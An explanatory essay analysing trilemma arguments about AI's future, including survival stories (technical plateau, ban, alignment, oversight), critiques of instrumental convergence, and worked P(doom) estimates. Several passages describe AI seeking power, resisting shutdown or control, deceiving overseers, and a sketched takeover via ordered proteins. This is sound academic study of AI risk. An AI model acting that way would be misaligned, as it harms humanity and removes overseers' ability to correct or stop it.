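# Trilemma Arguments About the Long-Run Future of AI

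## What a trilemma argument claims and how it can fail

A trilemma argument is an argument that at least one of several unwelcome propositions must be true. These propositions are called its horns, and there need not be exactly three. The best-known trilemma about artificial intelligence is that either AI stops improving, people make it safe, or it causes a catastrophe. It is aimed at someone who doubts all three because they see AI getting better every few months, know of no reliable method for making very capable systems safe, and find talk of catastrophe far-fetched. If the three options cover every possibility, at least one of those doubts is mistaken.

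*How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, gives a fuller version. Humanity escapes if a technical obstacle halts progress before AI can overpower people, if giving AI suitable goals turns out to be much easier than expected, or if sufficiently powerful decision makers stop the race and impose a moratorium. If none of these happens, the catastrophe is likely. Other trilemmas rest on quite different support. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, for instance, derives its horns from a formula that counts simulated minds. But they share a logical form, and therefore the weak points of that form.

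### The logical form

By De Morgan's law, the claim that at least one of a trilemma's horns A, B and C is true is equivalent to the claim that not-A, not-B and not-C cannot all hold. A list of outcomes, at least one of which must happen, can therefore be restated as a list of wishes, at least one of which must be given up. Economists use the second wording for the "impossible trinity", according to which a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own monetary policy all at once. Equivalently, every country lets its currency float, restricts capital or gives up monetary independence. The AI trilemma can likewise be restated as the claim that continued progress, no solution to the safety problem and no catastrophe cannot all hold.

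*Pick Two AI Trilemma* applies this wording to the design of individual systems. It conjectures that an AI can fully excel at two of generality, agency (choosing and pursuing open-ended goals) and alignment only by compromising the third. This can be restated as a list of outcomes, in which every AI system falls short in generality, agency or alignment, but the restatement does not support the conjecture. "Pick two" also suggests that any two of the properties can be combined, which does not follow from the three being incompatible. For example, if no general system could be aligned, even without agency, then no system could have all three properties, but no system could combine generality and alignment either.

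A list is exhaustive if it covers every possible outcome, and exclusive if no two of its items can both be true. A trilemma argument needs an exhaustive list but not an exclusive one, and the lists about AI are often not exclusive. Häggström imagines a future in which an obstacle delays superintelligence until 2070 and researchers solve a medium-hard alignment problem in the meantime. That future belongs partly under "technical obstacle" and partly under "alignment".

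People who overlook such overlaps commit the error of "affirming a disjunct", which Tomić (2021) analyses in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*. Tomić's example is a country that either keeps immigration at its present level or helps refugees close to the conflict they fled. It can do both, so we can't infer anything about its immigration policy from the fact that it helps refugees near the conflict. Similarly, if AI progress stalled, it would not follow that alignment would remain unsolved.

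### Two premises and a tautology

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a two-premise argument that AI threatens humanity. AI systems will become extremely powerful; if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Together the premises entail destruction, so anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject at least one of them. To reject the premise about power is to say that AI never gets that far. To reject the premise about destruction is to say that it does, and humanity survives anyway. Adding the case in which both premises hold completes the list:

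- AI does not become extremely powerful; or
- AI becomes extremely powerful and does not destroy humanity; or
- AI becomes extremely powerful and destroys humanity.

This list is a tautology, a statement whose form alone makes it true. "Either it does not rain, or it rains and the washing stays dry, or it rains and the washing gets wet" is true in the same way, but useless as a forecast. A reader can accept the list without knowing anything about AI, and will learn nothing about AI from it.

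The trilemma becomes a substantive claim when someone relabels its items. "Powerful and does not destroy humanity" covers every way humanity could survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI, but "alignment solved" covers only one of these, in which the AI does not destroy humanity because its goals do not lead it to. Replacing the long description with the short label therefore adds the claim that only good goals could keep powerful AI from destroying humanity.

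The claim that the three options are exhaustive is doubtful. Alongside technical barriers, a ban and alignment, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, as a fourth main route to survival. They also mention odder cases that don't fit cleanly under alignment or oversight. Several misaligned AI systems might hold one another in a stable conflict, or AI might repeatedly try to destroy humanity and fail each time through luck. They consider such luck less likely the longer it has to last, but even an improbable outcome stops a list from being exhaustive. The label "AI stops improving" also leaves out a case, because AI might fall short of extreme power if humanity forbids the research.

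An unstated assumption of this sort is a hidden premise. The argument needs it to make the list exhaustive or to make a horn unwelcome. Hidden premises are easy to miss because the relabelled version seems as certain as the original tautology.

A similar mistake is possible with longer lists. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways. Four involve an intent to kill, held by states, other human institutions, individuals or AI itself, and the fifth covers unintended cases. They call it "tautological" that human survival requires preventing all five, which is true because any one of them would be fatal. But preventing all five would be enough to avert such an event only if there is no sixth pathway. Every such event must be either intended or unintended,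 but the intent could lie with something missing from the list of four.

### The rule for probabilities

Few people are certain of any horn, so a trilemma is useful in practice because it constrains the probabilities they can assign to the horns. The probability that at least one horn is true cannot exceed the sum of the horns' separate probabilities. Someone who is certain that at least one horn is true must therefore assign them probabilities that sum to at least 1, while for someone who is only 90 per cent sure, the sum must be at least 0.9.

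A theorem that Patrick Suppes established in 1966, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains, gives the same rule in a form suited to reasoning by elimination. Define the uncertainty of a proposition as 1 minus its probability. The uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Now take as premises the list itself, "AI does not stop improving" and "people do not make AI safe". The conclusion is that AI causes a catastrophe, and the theorem yields

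P(catastrophe) ≥ P(list) − P(AI stops improving) − P(people make AI safe).

Someone who is confident that a trilemma's list is complete, and who gives low probability to two of its horns, must give high probability to the third. Suppose they give a probability of 0.1 to AI stopping and 0.2 to people making it safe. If they are certain that the list is complete, they must give catastrophe a probability of at least 0.7. If they are 90 per cent confident, they must give it at least 0.6.

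Many people who hold something like those two numbers would put catastrophe nearer 0.05, so they have to revise at least one of their estimates. They can raise the figure for catastrophe. They can keep it and raise the other two until these sum to at least 0.95. Or they can keep all three figures and lower their confidence in the list to 0.35 at most, which means accepting that the future will probably be something not on the list. Nothing in probability theory favours one of these repairs over the others, so a debater who says the sceptic "must" think catastrophe likely is assuming the sceptic will choose the first.

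The rule sets only a minimum, so the total can exceed 1 without inconsistency when horns overlap. For example, a person may think a long stall is 60 per cent likely and a solution to alignment 70 per cent likely, because both could happen.

Häggström applies this reasoning to opponents of a moratorium. He argues that they implicitly place so much credence in a technical obstacle or in easy alignment that they see no need for a halt, and he would like them to state and defend that credence openly. The request is reasonable, but the inference behind it also assumes that these opponents would not knowingly accept a sizeable risk of catastrophe for the sake of AI's possible benefits, and some might. Häggström makes an exception for people who oppose working towards a moratorium because they think it is impossible.

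### Ways to fail

Palomar College's *False Dilemma* describes two replies to an argument of this kind that have traditional names in logic. Going between the horns means finding an option that the list omits. Seizing a horn means accepting one of the options and denying that it is as bad as the argument claims. Trilemmas about AI are open to both replies, and to some others.

The classic trilemma with a missing horn is C. S. Lewis's argument that Jesus was God. In BBC radio talks that later became the book *Mere Christianity*, Lewis argued against the view that Jesus was a great moral teacher but not God. He said that anyone who made Jesus's claims was a lunatic, a liar, or the Lord, and that Jesus was evidently neither mad nor wicked, so he was God. In *If Jesus Wasn’t God, Was He Necessarily Either a Calloused Liar*, the biblical scholar Bart Ehrman derives these options from two questions: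 whether Jesus's claim to be God was true and, if it was false, whether Jesus knew that. The questions seem to cover every case, but both depend on Jesus having claimed to be God, which Ehrman disputes. On his reading, Jesus makes divine claims only in the Gospel of John, written some sixty years after Jesus's death, and not in the three earlier Gospels. The claim could then be a legend, which is a fourth option. Conservative scholars read the earlier Gospels differently, but even if they are right, Lewis's conclusion depends on the historical premise that Jesus claimed to be God, which none of the three horns mentions.

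In *Was Jesus Mad, Bad, or God?*, the philosopher Daniel Howard-Snyder, a Christian who accepts Lewis's conclusion, finds another gap in the argument. If Jesus's claim to be divine was false and he wasn't lying, he must have believed it. Lewis's word for this is "lunatic", which leaves out a person who is sane, honest and mistaken. Relabelling "powerful and harmless" as "alignment solved" is the same step. Howard-Snyder also shows how an argument by elimination weakens when its premises are only likely. He allows a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 that Jesus claimed to be divine, and 0.85 to 0.95 for ruling out each of lying, insanity and honest error in turn. Multiplying these generous figures gives the conclusion a probability between 0.43 and 0.77, and he recommends suspending judgement.

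In the AI case, Häggström himself identifies a missing horn, in which a pandemic or some other disaster unrelated to AI wipes out civilisation first. The tautology covers this possible future because AI never becomes extremely powerful in it, but "a technical obstacle halts progress" does not describe it, and it is not plausibly a way for humanity to survive.

An ambiguous phrase can hide a gap in an argument. Howard-Snyder criticizes two apologists, Peter Kreeft and Ronald Tacelli, for arguing that a mistaken Jesus would be "mentally bad" and therefore a lunatic. No single meaning of "mentally bad" makes both steps true. If it means "wrong about something important", a mistaken Jesus would be mentally bad but not necessarily a lunatic. If it means "clinically ill", he could be mistaken without being mentally bad.

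In arguments about AI, the word that causes trouble is usually "catastrophe". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. They do not count a future in which AI holds political control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. By contrast, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats rule by AI or by a small unelected group as a bad future even if everyone is materially well off. Whether a comfortable dictatorship counts as a failure therefore depends on which definition is used.

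In *Stages of Survival*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz addresses this problem by listing five outcomes. Either the world permanently lacks artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board), or humans keep control of it, with or without a catastrophe, or AGI takes control, with or without a catastrophe. Nearly every possible future fits somewhere on that list. But two people who expect exactly the same events could still classify them differently. Mowshowitz points out that people disagree about how to classify many scenarios, and that this is an underrated source of disagreement about the probability of doom.

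The time horizon, the period over which a claim such as "AI will plateau" is meant to hold, can shift between one horn and the next. A longer period makes it less likely that AI will still not have become extremely powerful by the end, and more likely that a catastrophe will have occurred at some point. If an argument takes one probability from a ten-year forecast and the other from a thousand-year forecast, its horns don't form a consistent list of possibilities. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne fix their period at a few thousand years. In reply to a critic who defends the prospects of alignment, they stress that they are considering failure over thousands of years, a span in which even nation-states pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophe. Thinking that alignment will hold for the next fifty years is therefore compatible with their view.

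A trilemma can also fail because one of its horns is not unwelcome, and this depends on the reader. Nobody objects to people making AI safe, so that horn troubles only those who think the problem is too hard to solve in time. Häggström treats a moratorium as something to work for, while a company building AI might consider it a disaster.

Finally, an author can make any list exhaustive by adding a catch-all such as "or anything else". Someone who gives 0.1 to AI stopping, 0.2 to people making it safe and 0.05 to catastrophe must then give at least 0.65 to "anything else", and learns from the argument only that they expect a surprise. A horn that looks specific can also contain a catch-all. Häggström gives easy alignment somewhat more credence than its best-known critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, do, mainly because of possible "unknown unknowns", since everyone may be confused about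 a very hard question. Part of the probability he gives to "alignment turns out to be easy" is therefore probability that the experts have misunderstood the problem.

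## Listing the ways humanity could survive powerful AI

Anyone who expects AI to "stop improving", or people to "make it safe", still has to say how. Cappelen and colleagues describe the four ways they consider most likely, which they call "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Ban: humanity forbids the research that would make AI extremely powerful. (Their own name for this is "cultural plateau".)
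- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI exists, and people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If none of these comes true, and humanity has no other way to survive, AI destroys humanity. The list is based on a model from accident prevention, where engineers compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

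"Extremely powerful" here means able to threaten humanity's survival. The horizon of a few thousand years makes every story harder to fulfil, since a treaty that holds for fifty years is not enough. Alignment is easier to fulfil than it sounds, because political control by AI does not count as destruction, so an AI that seizes power can still count as aligned.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that a list of survival stories shifts the burden of proof. A sceptic can dismiss a story about how AI might destroy humanity as speculative, but when asked to explain how humanity survives, they must choose a story and may find it just as speculative. The exercise is useful, but it does not settle who bears the burden of proof. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, notes that one could negate each item to get a list of "doom stories". Doom then requires all four survival stories to fail, and someone who regards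 survival as the normal result of a new technology can fairly ask why they all would.

### A barrier or a ban

One argument for a technical plateau is that superintelligence may not be a coherent idea. Intelligence involves learning, reasoning, language and creativity, which may not add up to a single quantity that one system has more of than another. Cappelen and colleagues mention Bostrom's answer, which is to imagine a mind that thinks like a human but a trillion times faster. But their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Millions of AI systems at roughly human level, in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, could threaten humanity through their numbers, so a barrier that stopped AI just above human level would come too late.

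They see little sign of a barrier lower down. Researchers can predict how a language model's accuracy will improve as they spend more computing power on training it, and human-level AI could itself speed up AI research. Sceptics reply that larger models will not learn to plan, and that developers will run out of human-written text. Recent evidence has undercut the doubt about planning. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with reasoning that filled 125 pages even in summary. Cappelen and colleagues answer more generally that such obstacles may matter for decades but hardly for millennia. That is a fair answer about the long run, but someone could accept it and still expect a plateau in the next twenty years.

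A ban would have to last just as long. Cappelen and colleagues consider banning AI above a certain level of power, though that line would be fuzzy. They also consider banning all machine learning, or even artificial computation itself by outlawing programming languages. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by monitoring the scarce chips that developers need to train large models. A taboo like the one against human cloning might also take hold.

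The main obstacle to a ban is that AI development is a race. Each developer stands to gain enormously from success, while everyone shares the risk, and a developer that stops does not reduce the risk from its rivals. A ban would therefore need worldwide agreement even if everyone accepted the danger, and many people do not. Delay makes a ban harder, because AI becomes more difficult to give up as people build it more deeply into the economy and their private lives.

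People might still decide on a ban through reflection, which is how they came to abolish slavery, or AI systems might persuade them. Cappelen and colleagues put more weight on accidents. A minor accident would probably change nothing, while one that killed half of humanity would surely bring a ban but is much less likely. People would also have to see AI as the obvious cause and believe that no small correction could fix the fault. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger. No accident has yet led people to restrict a technology for a thousand years.

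If accidents are the most likely route to a ban, preventing them can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a powerful AI in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology had not stopped it. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident, once it occurs, into support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

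Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose that mass unemployment, instead of an accident, could trigger a ban, so rapid automation might make one more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt this. They note that the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and the best counterexample they can find is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also argue that unrest in one country puts little pressure on another, and that rapid automation would make AI harder to remove.

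The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely, in the hope that an accident will rally support for a ban, uses the victims as a mere means to protect others. A regulator who is lax for some other reason, such as economic growth, avoids this moral objection, but then nobody is aiming for an accident that is bad enough to cause a ban and mild enough to survive. Accident leveraging as Cappelen and colleagues describe it also avoids the objection, since it begins only after the harm is done, but it still depends on luck to produce such an accident.

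### Alignment and its defenders

Survival by alignment asks surprisingly little of AI. A system need not be kind or wise, as long as it has no reason to destroy humanity. It could care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless expect trouble from several directions:

- Companies want AI workers that advance their interests against those of rival companies, so developers will build systems whose goals conflict with those of at least some people.
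- Almost any goal takes energy and hardware, which people also want, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. The name for this second idea is "instrumental convergence". An AI with no interest in humanity might also resist people's attempts to control it.
- Indifferent AI is of no use to its makers. If a system flew off into space, the laboratories would go back to work and build one that they could exploit.
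- The best-known method of alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people choose between pairs of a model's answers and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. It makes models easier to use, but it does not ensure that their goals carry over to new situations.

Svarc replies that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states also pursue long-term goals that favour some people over others, and they come into serious conflict, but these facts alone are a poor reason to expect them to wipe out humanity. That prediction would also need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with the psychology of the people who control them. Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point but respond that states hold back partly because they fear what their opponents could do to them, whereas humanity may have nothing that would deter a vastly more powerful AI.

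Svarc makes a similar objection to instrumental convergence. A father needs some power to care for his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. The step from wanting power to destroying humanity requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seizing power is the AI's best option overall even if doing so destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in the original paper, and adds that a capable AI might have many goals, some of which could favour deferring to people or avoiding violence.

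Cappelen and colleagues concede that researchers are still investigating how much force instrumental convergence has. They try to strengthen the argument by describing the conditions under which AI might live. If people constantly shut systems down, replace them with better models and take the product of their work, a desire for self-preservation becomes more dangerous. The argument then depends on an AI that seeks power, people who treat it very badly, and a catastrophe that results from the combination. Each of these is uncertain, but Cappelen and colleagues say the argument only has to lower the chance of alignment by a few percentage points.

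That remark shows that the two sides are closer than they seem. Svarc asks whether the challenges make it unreasonable to be highly confident in alignment. Cappelen and colleagues say they only want to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, and never meant to prove that it will fail. A reader could accept all of Svarc's points about missing steps and still think failure is a serious possibility, because showing that an argument for destruction is incomplete does not show that AI will be safe.

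Svarc is most persuasive about the evidence. The original paper relies on a study by Shah and colleagues of systems that learn the wrong goal despite correct feedback. One case is a model that asks a needless question before doing a sum, and Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to show the problem. The original paper also cites a Google DeepMind list of almost a hundred alignment failures, but half of them are older than the training method under criticism. Cappelen and colleagues respond with newer experiments in which leading models deceived their overseers. They do not answer Svarc's objection that companies have good commercial reasons not to build indifferent AI, and even better ones not to build AI that would kill their customers.

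### Oversight

Oversight matters when powerful AI exists and some of it would destroy humanity if it could. People then need ways to detect the danger and intervene. Cappelen and colleagues mention "lie detectors" that compare a model's statements with its internal representation of what is true, and a shutdown button that works on any system. Every such tool depends on something fallible, such as a supervisor or a switch, and they argue that oversight would have to work almost perfectly over thousands of years.

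They also doubt that successful oversight would last. As long as AI systems are safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, which creates new dangers, and developers will be tempted to give up a little control for a large gain in capability.

Much the same reasoning supports their doubts about bans, which somebody will want to break, and about indifferent AI, which developers will want to replace. Of the four stories, only a technical plateau needs nobody to maintain it. But humanity doesn't need one story to hold for the whole period. A ban could last for a century and then give way to alignment. The taxonomy can classify that future as a success for alignment, but the arguments that a ban won't last for millennia give no reason to doubt it.

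### How far the labels stretch

Several futures fit the four labels only loosely. In one, AI takes control of the Earth and leaves humans in what Cappelen and colleagues call a "wildlife refuge". They classify this as alignment because the AI's goals don't include destroying humanity, though they don't include serving it either. They admit that this isn't survival on some definitions, because people in the refuge may have little autonomy. Their own definition of destruction includes a loss of autonomy, so whether the refuge counts as survival or destruction depends on how much autonomy the AI leaves people.

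Escape into space is also hard to classify. People might settle on Mars, live on ships that keep fleeing forever, or find a planet where humans thrive and AI breaks down. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a kind of alignment too, because an AI with plenty of room may not care enough to pursue anyone. But if the AI wants to kill the refugees and can't reach them, they survive despite its goals and without anyone overseeing it. And if only a few thousand people escape, the population falls so drastically that the outcome counts as destruction.

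Another possibility is merger, in which people upload their minds and become one with AI. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the AI would spare humanity because it recognises the uploaded people as its own kind, which would again make merger a case of alignment. They also cite the judge Richard Posner, who observed that people regard early hominids as extinct, not as creatures that turned into modern humans. Whether merger counts as survival depends on what one thinks humanity is, which facts about AI can't settle. Cappelen and colleagues also define oversight broadly enough to include rescue by God, by aliens or by whoever runs the simulation we may be living in.

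Broad categories help to make the list exhaustive, but they weaken the case against each item. For example, the shortcomings of human feedback as a training method are a reason to doubt that developers will give AI good goals, but not that humans could find a planet where AI malfunctions. A reader who uses the difficulties of alignment research to estimate the probability of everything filed under "alignment" has left out the refuge, the escape and the merger. These may also be unlikely, but for different reasons. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their challenges have less force in such cases.

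The labels also overlap. Humanity might ban the research without knowing that scientific barriers also exist. Or progress might stop because money runs short and researchers come to disapprove of the work, which is partly a technical failure and partly a cultural one. Cappelen and colleagues therefore take the stories in order and ask whether each would save humanity if the earlier ones had failed. They compare this to estimating the chances of a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. If both send a boat, it doesn't matter which gets the credit. The castaway's chances depend on how likely the first company is to send a boat, and how likely the second is to send one if the first does not.

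Because this ordering prevents double counting, the borderlines don't affect an overall estimate of survival, though they matter more for deciding what to do. Cappelen and colleagues think a technical plateau requires very little of us, oversight calls for investment in detection, and alignment is a reason to treat AI systems well and perhaps extend rights to them. In replying to critics, they call the taxonomy "conceptual engineering", a useful way to divide up the future that others may improve. They have accepted one addition, proposed by the philosopher Leonard Dung, in which many powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest.

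### Other ways to divide the future

Häggström's trichotomy (a technical obstacle, easier alignment than expected, or a moratorium) does not include oversight, and he says that it is not a clean partition. In one of his mixed cases, developers could overcome either a technical obstacle or heavy regulation alone, but they give up when they face both. Because the second option requires alignment to be easier than expected, the list also omits the case where alignment is as hard as people fear and humanity survives because researchers solve it in time through enormous effort.

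Häggström is also asking about a much shorter period. He thinks there is a real risk that AI wipes out humanity by the early 2030s, and his reasons for hope concern the same period. AI progress might level off soon, since growth curves eventually flatten, although he sees no strong reason to expect it. Alignment might turn out to be easy if an objective morality exists, if any sufficiently intelligent being can know it and feels compelled to act on it, and if it favours humans. He doesn't rely on this possibility. He says only that the moratorium is up to us. Unlike the first two items, which are facts that humanity will discover, the moratorium is a decision, so estimating its probability partly means forecasting whether people will follow his advice.

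Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* reports the book's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. On this view, alignment by present methods is not a way to survive. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call a long, global ban on advanced AI development the "only real path forward".

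They do not think alignment is impossible. In an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute where Soares is president, Yudkowsky writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The problem is deadly because humanity has to succeed on the "first critical try". Researchers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but once a system is able to kill everyone, a single mistake leaves no chance to try again. Lessons from weak systems may also no longer apply, since some problems, such as an AI deliberately deceiving its programmers, may appear only at higher levels of ability.

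Yudkowsky partly supplies the mechanism that Svarc asks for by describing how an AI could get a weapon. The AI orders custom-made proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them, which produces microscopic machines that can kill everyone at once. The argument that an AI would have a motive to do this still depends on instrumental convergence and on the claim that developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend, so Svarc's question of how much power an AI would want remains open.

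The essay also uses "alignment" in an unusually wide sense. Yudkowsky writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and that he doesn't care how it was done. Under this definition, successful oversight would count as alignment, and the claim that only alignment can save people from powerful AI becomes true by definition. The essay's substantive claim is a separate one, that no method now in sight would work.

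A ban plays a different role in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than in the taxonomy. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a monitoring regime can't last forever and that "some other off-ramp will be needed". They suggest making humans smarter, which could help humans solve alignment. The ban is meant to provide time for this, so the objection that no ban lasts for thousands of years doesn't apply to it. The objection about racing still applies. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they answer that leaders who expect that they and their children will otherwise die will keep a treaty and help enforce it against the reckless. They agree that it is an open question whether leaders will come to believe this.

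An older list asks how good or bad life with AI would be, as well as whether humanity survives it. Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), sketched these possibilities:

- AI-Fizzle: AI runs out of steam and disappoints, much as nuclear power did.
- Futurama: AI brings a revolution like the industrial one and remains a tool, with large benefits on the whole.
- AI-Dystopia: the technology is similar, but it serves surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite.
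- Singularia: AI becomes something like a new species and treats people as a benevolent god would.
- Paperclipalypse: AI becomes something like a new species and drives humans to extinction.

Aaronson and Barak modelled their list on five worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. Impagliazzo's worlds corresponded to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, a claim Aaronson and Barak do not make for theirs. They chose extreme cases, did not try to be exhaustive, and expected that the world might mix the scenarios or move from one to another. When the physicist John Preskill asked where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson replied that it belonged under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards such a life as heaven, hell or neither.

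Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on nearly the same technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak say that some people could call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. Cappelen and colleagues would have to count both as survival, unless the dystopia takes away people's autonomy altogether. One reader of Aaronson and Barak's post said that some people who worry about AI are arguing about Futurama or AI-Dystopia and others about Singularia or Paperclipalypse, which would explain why they agree on so little.

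By July 2026 Barak was considering only bad outcomes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* sorts them into misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power in a few people, and a global shift towards authoritarian states. It also adds a catch-all called "hot mess". Barak says these families overlap. One example of a hot mess begins with job losses that turn the public against AI. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, the US government panics and withdraws new models from general use, and China starts a secret programme of its own. The catastrophe comes only at the end, when one side believes it has a brief advantage and strikes first.

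Barak expects things to go well, but guesses that if they go badly, it will be through a hot mess, the catch-all item on the list. A remedy for one of the other items can make this outcome more likely. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies, for example, makes misuse harder but also concentrates power. A pause in AI development carries a similar risk. Barak would keep it as an option if people can verify it, but very intrusive inspections could also put too much power in a few hands.

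### Slow harm and poor lives

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents a philosophical version of this worry and distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that are each survivable but together weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

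Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which no AI tries to take over the world. AI-made falsehoods have poisoned public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can break into networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official information, so efforts to restore order fail. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

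Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that harm can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent, since economies recovered from the pandemic. Even a century of severe harm would not be an existential catastrophe unless the damage were permanent.

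Vredenburgh uses the distinction to question whether a technical plateau would protect humanity. Fairly weak AI, embedded in banks, armies and governments, could make them fragile, and accidents would be a poor guide to this danger. Before the financial crisis, banks held shrinking cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not prompt stricter rules. The system looked sound until it passed a tipping point. Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests that central banks introduced afterwards.

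Cappelen and colleagues answer with a definition. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over several hundred years, it was able to destroy humanity, so it was extremely powerful in their sense and there was no technical plateau. This keeps the taxonomy intact, but it makes "extremely powerful" depend on how a society uses its machines as well as on what the machines can do. Evidence that AI's abilities were levelling off would then not be enough to show that humanity had reached a plateau. Someone who relied on the plateau story would also have to show that the world could live safely with the AI it already had.

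Vredenburgh's other objection concerns what counts as destruction. AI might compete with people for resources and leave them with so little that the average human life is barely worth living or worse. Vredenburgh considers this as bad as extinction, even if humans neither die out nor lose the freedom to choose. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition excludes this outcome and that other definitions may serve other purposes, but they doubt it would happen. If humans controlled AI or lived with it in peace, they would be unlikely to let their lives get that bad. If AI controlled humans and wanted their resources, Cappelen and colleagues see no clear reason why it would leave people enough to subsist on.

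An AI might stop there because, as Svarc says, wanting more of something does not mean wanting all of it. A system with a slight preference for keeping humans alive might set aside a small share for them and never increase it. The wildlife refuge on Cappelen and colleagues' list is such a future, and nothing guarantees that the refuge would be pleasant.

Slow harm also makes it hard to decide when to stop. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that one more model, or one more year of development, adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle permits it. But the principle would probably forbid all those years taken together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this year's development also makes next year's more likely, and that a government should count that as part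 of the risk. They add that a steadily rising risk must cross the principle's threshold at some point, even if nobody can tell when it has.

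## Putting probabilities on the list

Because the survival stories come in order, with each one judged on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed, it is possible to calculate with them. Cappelen and colleagues do this to estimate "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Write T for a technical plateau, B for a ban, A for alignment and O for oversight. If the list is exhaustive, AI destroys humanity exactly when all four fail, so

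P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not B | not T) × P(not A | not T, not B) × P(not O | not T, not B, not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

They compare this to a game with four coins, each with its own bias. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives and the game ends. If it lands tails, humanity must toss the second, and so on. Four tails mean destruction. The coins need not be independent, but the formula must use the bias each coin has once all the earlier coins have landed tails, which may differ from the bias it would otherwise have had. If the biases are defined this way, the formula is a theorem of probability, and the disputes are about which numbers to put into it and whether the list is complete.

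### Five sets of guesses

Cappelen and colleagues work out what several imaginary people would have to believe, rather than defending one estimate. The table shows, in per cent, the chance each person assigns to each story if the earlier ones have failed, and the resulting probability of doom.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
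| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |
| Alignment fan | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
| Ban fan | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 47.9 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65.6 |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne draw two conclusions. The first is that fairly ordinary disagreements about the stories lead to enormous disagreements about the chance of doom, because multiplication compounds them. This is correct, but one of their illustrations is wrong. In the preprint, they conclude that the strong optimist, who thinks each story nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, considers humanity's overall chance of survival 6,561 times higher. In fact, 6,561 is the ratio between the two chances of destruction, which are 65.61 per cent for the pessimist and 0.01 per cent for the optimist. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99 per cent and the pessimist's is 34.39 per cent, a ratio of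 about 2.9. The published version still applies the larger factor to survival.

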